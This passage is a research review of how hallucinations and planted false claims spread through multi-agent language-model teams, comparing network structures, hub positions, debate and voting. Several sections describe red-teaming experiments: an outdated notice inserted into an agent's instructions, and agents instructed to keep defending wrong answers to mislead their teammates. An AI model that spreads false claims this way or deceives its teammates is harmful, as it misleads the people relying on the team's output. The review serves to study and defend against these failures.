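Economists have studied related questions in groups of people. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) define persuasion bias as a failure to account for repetition in the information one receives. They show that when people have this bias, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected that person is, as well as on how accurate.

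*Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) explains the DeGroot model, a simple version of such learning. In each period, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the previous opinions of the agents it listens to, which may include itself. If the agents converge on a shared opinion, that opinion is a weighted average of their initial opinions, and an agent's weight is high if influential agents listen to it.

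Suppose five agents estimate the company's 2025 revenue. One says 80 million dollars and the others say 60 million. Each agent repeatedly takes the plain average of its own figure and its neighbors' figures. In a fully connected team, they settle on 64 million. In a two-way star, they settle on 67.7 million if the hub made the mistake and 63.1 million if an outer agent did. Full connection therefore does slightly worse than the star when an outer agent is wrong, but much better when the hub is wrong.

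The gap widens in larger groups. According to the survey *Networks* (2016), Golub and Jackson proved that such groups learn efficiently only if the influence of prominent individuals shrinks to zero as the network grows. In this example, the hub's influence approaches one third as more agents join the star, while each agent's influence in a fully connected team keeps shrinking. Persuasion bias therefore makes unequal connection dangerous, and a fully connected team, the densest structure possible, connects everyone equally.

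The theory needs some adjustment even for people. In an experiment reported in *Influential listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012), participants gained influence by listening to many others, as well as by having many listeners. Persuasion bias alone would not predict this.

*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) applies the DeGroot model to language agents. On HiddenBench, a discussion benchmark, groups of 24 agents adopted the answer of a confident but wrong hub when a setting called context width was narrow. A wide setting raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. Groups of 16 agents playing the deception game Werewolf gained 61 points. These results fit the theory's prediction about the danger of hubs, although the DeGroot model describes many hallucinations imperfectly. An agent that receives 80 million from one sender and 60 million from another will probably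 choose one figure or check the chart, not report a weighted average such as 67.7 million.

Averaging over many rounds also doesn't describe agents that write once, in order. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) studies such agents and finds that early ones gain undue influence over the eventual consensus. Density can substantially change the probability that a sequential group learns the truth, although it has no effect on DeGroot learning in large networks.

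The eight paths in the dense acyclic team illustrate why. Suppose all five agents read the chart independently, their readings are equally reliable, and each agent treats every earlier message as independent evidence. The fifth agent then counts the first agent's reading eight times, the second's four times, the third's twice, and the fourth's and its own once each. If the first agent misread the chart and the other four read it correctly, the fifth agent sees eight units of evidence on each side and can't decide. In a chain, where each message sums up all the evidence so far, it would count four correct readings against one wrong one. This is a stronger argument against density than the contagion threshold, at least for acyclic teams, because it applies even when every agent looks at the evidence, but it depends on agents not recognizing that the messages overlap.

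### Sparse communication among scientists

Philosophers of science reached a similar conclusion about density. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, simulated scientists who choose between two options, such as an old drug that works in 50 percent of cases and a new one that works in 50.1 percent. The scientists don't know whether the new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. Each one uses the drug that currently looks better, then applies the rules of probability to update their beliefs based on their own results and those of any neighbors in the network.

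Scientists who use the old drug produce no data about the new one. If an unlucky series of results leads everyone to abandon the new drug, the group never discovers its mistake. Everyone in a fully connected group sees the unlucky results at once, but in a ring only the neighbors see them, so the others are more likely to continue with the new drug and eventually correct the error. Zollman found that denser groups agreed sooner but were more often wrong, a result now known as the Zollman effect.

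*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings and found the effect only when learning was hard. With ten scientists who each collected 1,000 results per round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than 2 percentage points when the new drug worked in 51 percent of cases, and vanished at 52.5 percent. The advantage also shrank in large groups. With 100 scientists and a success rate of 50.1 percent, the ring reached the right answer in all runs and the fully connected group in 99.12 percent, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the fully connected group took 20.

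Other assumptions can reverse the result. Rosenstock and colleagues report that Kummerfeld and Zollman, in a later model, found that fully connected groups did better when scientists often tried the option that looked worse. Holman and Bruner found that connected groups also did better when some members were biased and simply tried to persuade the others. That case is closer to a planted false claim than Zollman's original model, where all the scientists are honest and share real data.

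Experiments with people have also had mixed results. Rosenstock and colleagues cite two that provide some evidence that sparse communication helps. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) describes an experiment by Mason and Watts in which groups with shorter paths between members earned more, even on complex problems. According to later work the paper reviews, a network's effect depends on how its members use what they learn from others.

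For language agents, the most relevant part of Zollman's model is that agreement stops the search for evidence. Once every agent in the revenue case accepts 80 million, none has a reason to look at the chart again. Cutting connections could delay agreement, but it would also delay a correction from an agent that had read the chart properly. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest other ways to prevent premature agreement, such as having some members keep testing the less popular option and setting minimum standards of evidence. Similarly, agents reading a chart could each record their own reading before seeing the others'.

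## Experiments that varied the communication structure

Four studies compare communication structures directly. Yu and colleagues gave teams image tasks and let hallucinations arise on their own, while the other three studies planted false claims in text. Structure or position mattered in all four, but the fully connected structure was clearly worst only in the image study.

### Four structures for image tasks

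The teams in that study follow MacNet's design. The agents that write answers are called actors, and every connection between them has a critic. The earlier actor asks for feedback, the critic suggests improvements and requests a revision, and the next actor writes the revised answer. Yu and colleagues left out managers and specialized roles, so the actors have equal status and differ only in their place in the order.

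The table gives the snowballing scores of teams running on LLaVA-NeXT-7B without any remedy. Higher scores are worse. AMBER covers attributes and relations, which POPE does not, and the other two benchmarks contain harder questions.

| Structure | POPE | AMBER | MMHal-Bench | HallBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered | 21.5 | 20.5 | 31.6 | 36.4 |
| Linear | 25.7 | 26.8 | 35.3 | 40.2 |
| Random | 23.4 | 23.8 | 36.8 | 42.5 |
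| Fully connected | 29.1 | 31.1 | 40.8 | 47.4 |

The fully connected teams did worst on every benchmark, as Yu and colleagues expected. The ranking of the other structures doesn't follow density. A layered team has more connections than a chain of the same size (eight versus five in the earlier six-agent example), yet it scored 3.7 to 6.3 points lower. Random teams did better than chains on two benchmarks and worse on the other two.

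Depth may explain the layered result better. In the six-agent example, a claim can pass through at most three agents in the layered team, but through all six in the chain. A fully connected team that runs in a fixed order also has a route through all six, along with many shorter ones. An error in the layered team therefore has fewer chances to grow. Agents in the same layer also can't read each other's output, so the next layer receives descriptions that at least two agents wrote separately.

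Yu and colleagues did not vary depth alone, however, and their score may exaggerate its effect. The score gives extra weight to late agents, and this extra weight grows with depth, so a deeper team can score higher than a shallower one even if severity rises by the same amount from first agent to last in both.

### Worse snowballing scores with better answers

The same teams rank in almost the reverse order by accuracy. On POPE, the fully connected team of LLaVA-NeXT-7B agents was right 91.0 percent of the time, the random team 90.4 percent, the chain 88.6 percent and the layered team 87.0 percent. All six of the smaller models that Yu and colleagues tested answered POPE more accurately in a fully connected team than in a chain, by 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points.

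The two results are compatible only if the snowballing score measures something other than wrong final answers. The fully connected team got 9 percent of the POPE questions wrong. Each question scores at most 100, so these questions account for at most 9 points of the average score of 29.1. If the average covers all questions, at least 20 points come from questions that the team got right in the end, so earlier agents must have hallucinated badly on many of them before a later agent corrected the answer. If the average covers only questions on which some agent hallucinated, the fully connected team may have hallucinated on fewer questions but more severely.

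Image captions offer a useful check because one caption contains many claims. The benchmark CHAIR measures the share of captions that mention at least one object missing from the image. Layered teams had a lower share than chains with all six models, by 0.4 to 3.4 percentage points, so their advantage does not depend on the snowballing score. The disadvantage of full connection was not consistent on CHAIR, where fully connected teams had a higher share than chains with two of the models and a lower share with the other four.

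The fully connected teams may have given better answers partly because they had more critics. A chain that revised its answer as often might be just as accurate, or its errors might snowball just as badly. Yu and colleagues also tested models with 13 to 34 billion parameters, but only in fully connected teams, so their results don't show whether structure matters as much for larger models.

### Rings, full connection and hubs over five rounds

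Jamshidi used newer models and let agents send messages back and forth. The team had six agents, two each on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Over five rounds, they discussed 1,317 questions, most from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The table gives the results when some claims were planted and the team had no defense.

| Structure | Hallucination rate | Amplification factor | Cascade size |
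|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9.1% | 1.18 | 2.1 |
| Fully connected | 12.6% | 1.37 | 4.8 |
| Scale-free | 13.9% | 1.45 | 5.6 |

The ring did best, which supports the density argument. But the scale-free structure did worst, even though it has fewer connections than a fully connected one. Jamshidi attributes this to hubs, which pass a false claim on to much of the team.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The amplification factors of the ring and the scale-free structure differ by 0.27, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.35. Jamshidi reports no confidence interval for the much smaller difference of 0.08 between full connection and the scale-free structure. It is also unclear which models occupied the hubs, and an unreliable model at a hub could account for much of the result. A team of six GPT-5.3 agents had an amplification factor of 1.49, compared with 1.20 for six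 DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents, which is a slightly larger difference than the one between the ring and the scale-free structure.

Jamshidi doesn't define cascade size, which is presumably meant to show how far a false claim spreads. It can't be the number of different agents that adopt a claim, because it reached 7.6 in a six-agent team when the share of planted claims was highest.

Without planted claims, the amplification factor was 0.94, a slight decline, but a second table lists 1.00 for what appears to be the same condition. The tables also differ on the hallucination rate (1.8 or 0.6 percent) and the reproduction number (0.34 or 0.04). When two agents coordinated their false claims, accuracy was 90.3 percent in one table and 81.7 percent in the other. One list of the models includes Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, instead of Qwen3.8-Max.

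The rankings may be more reliable than the sizes of the effects. For Jamshidi's three ways of introducing false claims, the reported factors don't match the round-by-round rates, but both rank the three in the same order. The three structures can't be checked this way because the paper doesn't break down the round-by-round rates by structure.

The runs without planted claims aren't either. Jamshidi's experiments therefore show that structure affects how a team handles planted falsehoods, but they can't show whether dense connection amplifies the agents' own mistakes.

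### One outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested software frameworks that developers already use. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. After each message, they counted how many agents had relied on the notice.

The notice spread at different speeds in different structures. In LangChain and MetaGPT, which Xie and colleagues class as chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In the stars, LangGraph and CrewAI, it reached the workers suddenly once the hub had adopted it. In AutoGen and CAMEL, where every agent reads a shared conversation, it had spread through the team by the third message.

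Team size explains part of this difference. The AutoGen and CAMEL teams had three agents, and the others had four. If one agent writes at a time, it takes at least three messages for all three agents to repeat the notice, and at least four in a chain of four.

By the end, the notice had reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, even though some teams included a reviewer or a quality-assurance role. In the sixth, LangChain, it reached an average of 89.2 percent of agents. A small team can therefore fail completely in any of the three structures, but the final rates are too similar to say much about which structure resists false claims best. A structure that slows a false claim by one or two messages will look no better than the others if the experiment runs until every agent has adopted the claim.

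The two chains also have more connections than a strict chain would. In LangChain, each agent received the accumulated output of the agents before it, and in MetaGPT, later roles read several earlier documents. If the second agent left out the notice, the third could still find it in the first agent's output, whereas in a strict chain it would be lost. Both frameworks are closer to a fully connected team running in a fixed order, so the comparison doesn't include a strict chain.

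Placing the notice in an agent's instructions probably helped it spread too, since models are trained to follow instructions. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message instead, it almost never reached the final product in most settings. The main exception was MetaGPT on multi-step logic and calculation problems, where 46.7 percent of the final products contained the claim. The first experiment measured the share of agents and this one measured the share of final products, but the difference in results is large enough to suggest that a claim's apparent authority strongly affects how far it spreads.

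Frameworks with the same structure also differed in how often their final products contained the false claim, as well as in their fitted adoption rates. LangGraph and CrewAI both use a star structure, but when the false claims were worded more persuasively, 98 to 100 percent of LangGraph's final products contained the claim, compared with 32 to 52 percent of CrewAI's.

### A seed at the hub or at a leaf

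Position had its clearest effect, across all the studies, in the two star networks. When Xie and colleagues placed the seed at the hub, the infection rate was 100 percent in both frameworks. When they placed it at an outer agent, the rate was 15.9 percent in CrewAI and 9.7 percent in LangGraph. The outer agents communicate mainly through the hub, so a false claim from one of them has to pass through the hub to reach the others.

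The leaf rates are surprisingly low, since a single agent that adopts the claim already makes up 25 percent of a team of four. Either the seeded worker often didn't adopt the false claim it was given, or the rate measures something other than the share of agents. One possible reason for the low rates is that LangGraph's hub selects which worker acts next, so a worker with a false claim may never get to write.

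The hub's connections probably explain only part of the difference. In the contagion model, while the claim is still rare, a seed at the hub of a four-agent star eventually leads to √3, or about 1.7, times as many adoptions as a seed at a leaf. The observed ratios were 6.3 and 10.3. In both frameworks, the hub is also the manager, which gives the workers their tasks and decides what to do with their results. A worker may treat a false claim from its manager as part of the assignment, whereas a manager may treat one from a worker as something to review.

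If a hub is dangerous because it has many connections, removing some of them should help. But if the danger comes from its authority, the hub would mislead its remaining workers just as easily, and checking its instructions would be the better remedy.

### Five structures with and without a planted agent

In *NetSafe*, Miao Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied teams without a manager. (A different Yu, Xinlei Yu, led the image study.) Six agents running on GPT-4o-mini first answered a question alone, then revised their answers over nine more turns after reading their neighbors' answers and reasons. In some runs, one or two agents were told to defend a wrong answer throughout. The accuracy figures cover only the other agents.

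The structures were a chain, a ring, a binary tree, a full mesh and what the paper calls a star. The published measurements for the star fit one whose outer agents also form a ring, which has ten directly connected pairs instead of a pure star's five. Efficiency, the average of 1 divided by the number of steps between each pair of agents, is 0.667 for a pure star of six agents and 0.833 for one with the outer ring. The paper reports 0.833. A published measure of the hub's importance also matches the version with the ring.

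The table shows the percentage of correct answers after the last turn for 153 simple factual statements and 113 math problems. The column headings give the number of planted agents.

| Structure | Connected pairs (of 15) | Facts, none | Facts, one | Facts, two | Math, none | Math, one | Math, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 93.7 | 84.2 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 83.7 | 82.7 |
| Binary tree | 5 | 92.6 | 75.0 | 63.4 | 87.6 | 83.0 | 68.1 |
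| Ring | 6 | 91.8 | 78.2 | 71.7 | 88.8 | 83.9 | 79.7 |
| Star with outer ring | 10 | 92.9 | 66.8 | 57.0 | 89.4 | 84.8 | 73.2 |
| Fully connected | 15 | 93.5 | 80.4 | 58.5 | 89.4 | 85.8 | 73.5 |

Without a planted agent, final accuracy differed by less than 2 percentage points across the five structures on both sets. The exchange lowered accuracy on facts by at most 1.7 points and raised it on math by 0.6 to 2.5 points. Dense connection did not amplify the agents' own errors on these questions.

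With one planted agent, accuracy on facts differed sharply between structures. *NetSafe* concludes that more connected teams are more vulnerable. The star's drop to 66.8 percent fits this conclusion, but the results for the other structures don't. The fully connected team had the second-highest accuracy on facts and the highest on math. The tree scored 9 points lower than the chain on facts, although both have the same number of connections.

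One likely reason is that dense connections also deliver honest messages. In the fully connected team, every honest agent reads the planted agent's message along with four honest ones. In the star, the planted agent is the hub, so every honest agent still reads its message, but with only two honest ones, from the neighbors on the outer ring. In the chain, the planted agent is at the end, so only one agent reads its message directly.

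A second planted agent largely removed this protection. Accuracy on facts in the fully connected team fell from 80.4 to 58.5 percent, well below the ring's 71.7 percent. Each honest agent now read two false messages and three honest ones, but the planted agents never dropped the false claim, while honest agents could adopt it. Any honest agent that did then spread it to the others.

Full connection could also help agents correct errors. When the task was to judge stereotypes about groups of people, honest agents resisted a planted agent almost perfectly in every structure. In the fully connected team, they raised the planted agent's accuracy from 4.7 to 22.8 percent, despite its instructions. In the tree, that agent's accuracy never exceeded 10.9 percent. Corrections spread better through the denser structure, as the extended contagion model would predict for a claim that agents readily recognize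 as wrong.

### Centrality and the position of the planted agent

The planted agent's position fits the ranking of structures by accuracy on facts better than density does. *NetSafe* reports the planted agent's eigenvector centrality, which is high for agents whose neighbors are themselves well connected. It was 0.23 at the end of the chain, 0.41 in both the ring and the fully connected team, 0.51 at the root of the tree and 0.54 at the hub of the star. Accuracy on facts fell in the same order, as did accuracy on a third set of questions, about common sense.

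The rank correlation between centrality and accuracy was −0.90 on facts and on common sense, and 0.10 on math. A strong negative correlation is what we would expect if a more central liar does more damage, though with only five structures the pattern could still be a coincidence. *NetSafe* averages the three correlations to −0.57 and concludes that centrality is a poor predictor of safety.

A more direct test, moving the planted agent within each structure, gave weaker results. On the commonsense questions, accuracy rose only from 53.5 to 55.5 percent when the agent moved from the hub of the star to the outer ring, and from 57.5 to 58.0 percent when it moved from the root of the tree to one of the root's children. In the chain, accuracy rose from 65.4 to 67.5 percent when the agent moved from the end to the more central second position, although under the centrality argument it should have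 fallen.

These effects are tiny compared with those in CrewAI and LangGraph. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. In *NetSafe*, the hub has no authority over the other agents and can't keep them from writing. The outer agents also read each other's messages, so a false claim can spread without passing through the hub. The planted agent argues its case in every turn, which gives even an outer agent many chances to persuade the hub.

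The star still did worse than any other structure in the main commonsense test when the planted agent was an outer one. A hub can therefore be a weak point even if it starts out honest, because once an outer agent has persuaded it, every other agent reads the false claim from the hub in the next turn.

Tests on the factual statements also covered three more structures. A layered team of six agents ended at 85.2 percent and a star with two hubs at 81.2 percent. A grid of nine agents reached 85.6 percent, but its larger size makes it less directly comparable. The layered team's good result agrees with the image study, though its one-point lead over the chain is too small to mean much.

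### Comparing the studies

The table lists the structures in each study from least to most affected. For *NetSafe*, it uses the factual statements with one planted agent.

| Study | Source of the false claims | Measure | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | The models' own errors in reading images | Snowballing score on HallBench | Layered, linear, random, fully connected |
| Jamshidi | Claims planted in text | Amplification factor | Ring, fully connected, scale-free |
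| Xie and colleagues | A notice in the first agent's instructions | Share of agents relying on it | No useful ranking, because five of six frameworks reached 100% |
| *NetSafe* | An agent that always defends a wrong answer | Accuracy of the other agents | Chain, fully connected, ring, tree, star with outer ring |

The choice of measure alone can reverse a ranking. The fully connected image teams rank worst by snowballing score but best by accuracy on POPE. Someone who needs a correct final answer would choose a different structure from someone who needs every intermediate message to be reliable, for example because other software acts on those messages.

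The best structure may also differ between planted and natural errors. A planted agent in *NetSafe* keeps arguing no matter what it reads, but a model that misreads a chart may accept a correction. The runs without planted agents are the only text results here that compare structures on natural errors, and they show almost no difference. However, the questions were short and had definite answers, which agents could often check from their own knowledge. The hallucinations in the image study were also natural, and results did differ between structures, but the structures also varied in their number of critics and revisions.

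The amount of communication also affects amplification. In Jamshidi's experiments, the amplification factor rose from 1.00 after one round to 1.34 after five and 1.68 after ten. The increase of 0.34 between five and ten rounds was larger than the 0.27 difference between the ring and scale-free structures. The factor also rose with team size, from 1.18 for three agents to 1.61 for twelve.

Agents in a dense team read more text even when the number of turns is equal, and this may matter more for image tasks than for simple factual questions. None of the four studies held the amount of text constant.

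The choice of model matters at least as much as the structure. When *NetSafe* repeated the factual test with Claude 3 Haiku and one planted agent, the chain was again best and the star again worst. But Haiku's final accuracy was only 9.4 percent in the star and 28.6 percent in the chain, where GPT-4o-mini's was 84.2 percent. Both models, like LLaVA-NeXT-7B, are small and old by late-2026 standards. If a current model almost never accepted false claims, the structure would have little effect. Jamshidi used more recent models and still found differences between structures, but the inconsistent tables make the size of those differences hard to judge.

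Some of the differences between structures could also be due to chance. *NetSafe* averages three runs and reports variances of around 0.001, which is a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points if accuracy was on a scale from 0 to 1. The 17-point gap between the chain and the star on facts is far too large to be this kind of noise, but the 2-point gap between the ring and the fully connected team could be.

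### Density without hubs, and hubs without density

Comparing a ring with a fully connected team best isolates the effect of density in these data. Within each structure, every agent has the same number of connections, so there is no hub, and the planted agent's position makes no difference. The table gives the fully connected team's accuracy in *NetSafe* minus the ring's, in percentage points.

| Planted agents | Facts | Common sense | Math |
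|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.6 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| One | +2.2 | −3.2 | +2.0 |
| Two | −13.2 | −14.4 | −6.2 |

Density made little difference with zero or one planted agents but was clearly harmful with two. Jamshidi's comparison of the same two structures, with factors of 1.18 and 1.37, also suggests that density does harm when false claims are planted. The contagion argument therefore seems to hold when a false claim has enough persistent support, but not when it comes from a single agent surrounded by others that recognize it as false. The support needed probably depends on how easily the agents can recognize the claim as false.

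The closest comparison for the effect of hubs is between the chain and the tree, which have five connections each. With two planted agents, the tree did 18 points worse on facts and nearly 15 points worse on math. These gaps are larger than those between the ring and the fully connected team, which differ in their number of connections. Part of the difference may come from where the planted agents were placed, since a single planted agent was at the end of the chain but at the root of the tree. The tree's shorter distances may also have mattered, because a false claim needs up to five steps to cross the chain but at most four to cross the tree.

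## When communication between agents reduces hallucination

Agents can use the same connections that spread false claims to share evidence against them. Many developers connect agents so that they can correct each other in this way, and some experiments have found fewer hallucinations after agents communicated than before.

### The case for communication

Checking a claim is often easier than getting it right initially. For example, GPT-4 identified most of its own mistakes in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

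Agents can also outvote a mistake. If three agents read the revenue chart separately and each misreads it 10 percent of the time, two or more of them will misread it in only 2.8 percent of cases. Even then, their wrong figures may differ, whereas correct readings always agree.

Communication can reduce hallucination by letting an agent with evidence correct agents that are guessing. Suppose one agent opens a company's filing while two others guess the same wrong figure from memory. A majority vote would choose the wrong figure. If the first agent can quote the filing to the other two, they have a reason to change their answers. This works only if evidence persuades agents more than a confident guess does.

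### Three models in a row

The sequential study by Jamshidi and colleagues is the clearest report of declining hallucination. They ran 500 cascades, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They planted no false claims in these runs. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. In the three-agent cascades, the third agent therefore read both other agents' answers, which is the densest communication possible when three agents write in a fixed order.

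With two agents, the hallucination score fell from 0.413 to 0.345, and factual accuracy fell from 0.795 to 0.790. With three, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 and accuracy from 0.789 to 0.769. Since both measures fell, it is unclear whether later agents corrected false claims or just dropped and softened them. To find out, Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims between consecutive answers.

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
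|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Hallucination kept | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Hallucination weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Hallucination amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed into another claim | 2.1% | 1.3% |

The agents most often corrected claims, but they weakened or deleted nearly as many. The table has no row for true claims that survived, so it doesn't show how often agents damaged true claims. "Corrected" means only that the automated score of the matched claim improved enough. A heavily reworded claim could count as deleted if the program found no match for it.

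GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main runs, but Jamshidi and colleagues also tested all six possible orders of the three models.

| Last model | Final hallucination score (two orders) | Final factual accuracy (two orders) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263, 0.271 | 0.772, 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286, 0.304 | 0.776, 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326, 0.338 | 0.789, 0.791 |

GPT-5.3's hallucination score was about 0.09 lower when it wrote last than when it wrote first, and its accuracy stayed the same. This is better evidence that communication reduces hallucination than the headline result, because it compares a model with itself. The rest of the headline drop, about 0.06, seems to come from having LLaMA write the final answer, as does most of the loss in accuracy.

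Some of the improvement may not require a second agent. A single model that revised its own answer scored 0.371, compared with 0.418 for a single answer without revision. If that model was GPT-5.3, self-revision achieved about half the improvement that the other two models did. A single model with retrieved documents scored 0.352 and had the highest accuracy of any method, 0.815, although another table in the paper gives these figures as 0.333 and 0.798.

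### What a 17-fold amplification means

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, compared team designs on practical tasks such as financial research, web browsing and software repair. The latest version of their study covers 260 configurations of models, tasks and team designs. In the independent design, agents work in parallel without communicating. In the centralized design, a coordinator assigns work and checks the results. In the decentralized design, all agents communicate with each other, and the hybrid design combines a coordinator with some direct communication between agents. All designs had the same average budget of reasoning tokens, a control missing from the previous section's topology experiments.

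The study uses two measures of error amplification. The task-level ratio is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. The trace-level factor uses the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The last column below shows the task-level ratio, calculated from the average success rates.

| Design | Trace-level factor | Average success rate | Ratio of failure rates |
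|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The independent teams failed 63 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for a single agent, so they did not give 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above the values in the table, perhaps because they averaged separate ratios instead of dividing averages. The ratio also depends heavily on the task. For centralized teams, it works out to 0.57 in financial analysis and 1.66 in the Minecraft planning test.

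The trace-level factor is easy to misread. In a January 2026 summary of an earlier version of the study, which had 180 configurations, Kim and colleagues described it as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The latest version defines it as extra work, which is also puzzling. Independent teams took only 58 percent more turns than a single agent, so the factor of 17.2 can't be a multiple of their total work. The study also records no coordination failures for these teams, since they have nothing to coordinate. The factor had no significant effect of its own on success once the analysis accounted for other features of coordination.

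The independent design is also a poor test of how agents perform without communicating, because its final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. If one agent reports revenue of 60 million and another reports 80 million, both figures can end up in the answer. The comparison therefore can't show whether agents need to communicate or whether a final step that chooses between their answers would be enough.

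A breakdown by type of error gives more direct evidence that communication helps. Numerical drift means calculation errors have accumulated until a figure is more than 5 percent off, and context omission means an agent ignores something established earlier.

| Error | Baseline | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
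| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Context omission | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |

Decentralized teams are fully connected, yet they made fewer errors of all three types than agents that never talked. But more communication didn't always help. Hybrid teams had 26.4 percent numerical drift, which was higher than the baseline, and their agents misunderstood messages or got in each other's way in 12.4 percent of cases, versus 3.2 percent for decentralized teams.

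### Debate against a simple vote

Multi-agent debate is the best-studied way of using communication to correct errors. Du and colleagues proposed it in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) and reported gains in arithmetic and strategic reasoning. In the procedure that Wynn, Satija and Hadfield describe in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), each agent first answers alone. In every later round, it reads the others' answers and reasons and may revise its own. A majority vote after the last round decides the team's answer. The vote alone might explain why a team beats a single agent, so that result is not enough to show that discussion helps.

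In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effects of voting and debate. They gave five agents seven sets of questions and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after debate. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Fully connected debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
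| Fully connected debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Sparse debate, five rounds | 71.6 | 67.5 |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Debate through a central agent, five rounds | 66.7 | 56.7 |

Voting without debate had the highest average accuracy for both models. For Qwen, this advantage came entirely from simple arithmetic, where voting was right 99 percent of the time and fully connected debate only 76 percent after two rounds. On the other six sets, debate and voting were nearly equal, at 73.4 and 73.2 percent. For Llama, debate scored about 2.5 points lower than voting even without the arithmetic.

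Density made little difference. Fully connected and sparse debates scored within about a point of each other in every comparison in the table. Debate through a central agent did worst, although centralized teams did fairly well in Kim and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that the central agent here writes the new answer for the whole group, so a small model in that role can replace several correct answers with its own mistake.

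Choi and colleagues explain the weak results with a model of belief. Suppose an agent's belief corresponds to three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer with a probability of 60 percent. It reads the answer of another agent with the same belief and adds a point for whatever that agent said. Its belief in the right answer rises to 4/6 with a probability of 60 percent and falls to 3/6 with a probability of 40 percent. The expected value is

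0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6,

exactly where it started. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale. In this model, debate moves individual beliefs up and down but doesn't improve them on average.

The result follows from the assumption that a right answer and a wrong one carry equal weight. The theory leaves out reasons and evidence, which are supposed to make debate work. In the experiments, however, the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, which suggests that the reasons these small models exchanged had little net effect. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this theory with one by Hu and colleagues, in which agents infer a hidden concept behind the question and debate outperforms voting under certain conditions.

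Debate can make a majority vote less accurate even if it doesn't reduce the average agent's accuracy. Five independent agents that are each right 80 percent of the time produce a correct majority 94 percent of the time. If discussion brings them all to the same answer without making each agent more accurate, the majority is right only 80 percent of the time.

To see how much debate could improve accuracy, Choi and colleagues let any Qwen agent that reached the right answer keep it. Average accuracy after five fully connected rounds rose from about 71 to 82.9 percent, well above voting without debate. This method isn't usable in practice because it requires knowing the right answer, but it shows that the agents often found correct answers and then abandoned them. Two practical versions, which favored the previous round's majority answer, reached 75.2 and 75.8 percent, slightly below voting.

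Debate has done better in some other studies. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that debate consistently reduced single-agent errors on the question set StrategyQA, and that accuracy rose slightly with more agents. In *Hear Both Sides* (2026), agents received only messages selected to preserve diversity, and this method beat a majority vote in eight of twelve comparisons. Neither result contradicts the finding that unrestricted discussion often adds little to a vote.

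### Right answers lost in discussion

To study teams that mix stronger and weaker models, Wynn and colleagues formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested each group on commonsense questions, the general-knowledge test MMLU and school mathematics. A vote after two rounds of debate was less accurate than a vote on the first answers in 21 of the 30 cases. All ten groups got worse on commonsense questions, while six improved in mathematics. Many of these changes are within the margin of error, but the largest are not. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 40 to 28 percent in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents, and rose from 57.8 to 63.4 percent in a group with one agent of each model.

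Among agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Wynn and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. It didn't help, and in many cases agents abandoned even more correct answers. The instruction gives agents a reason to prefer correct answers, but it doesn't help them work out which answers are correct.

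How well debate works depends heavily on the agents' initial answers. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a study of logical reasoning, agents that began in a correct majority ended up right more than 97 percent of the time. When agents faced an incorrect majority, performance varied widely between models. Debate among these agents was therefore most reliable when a majority vote would already have given the right answer.

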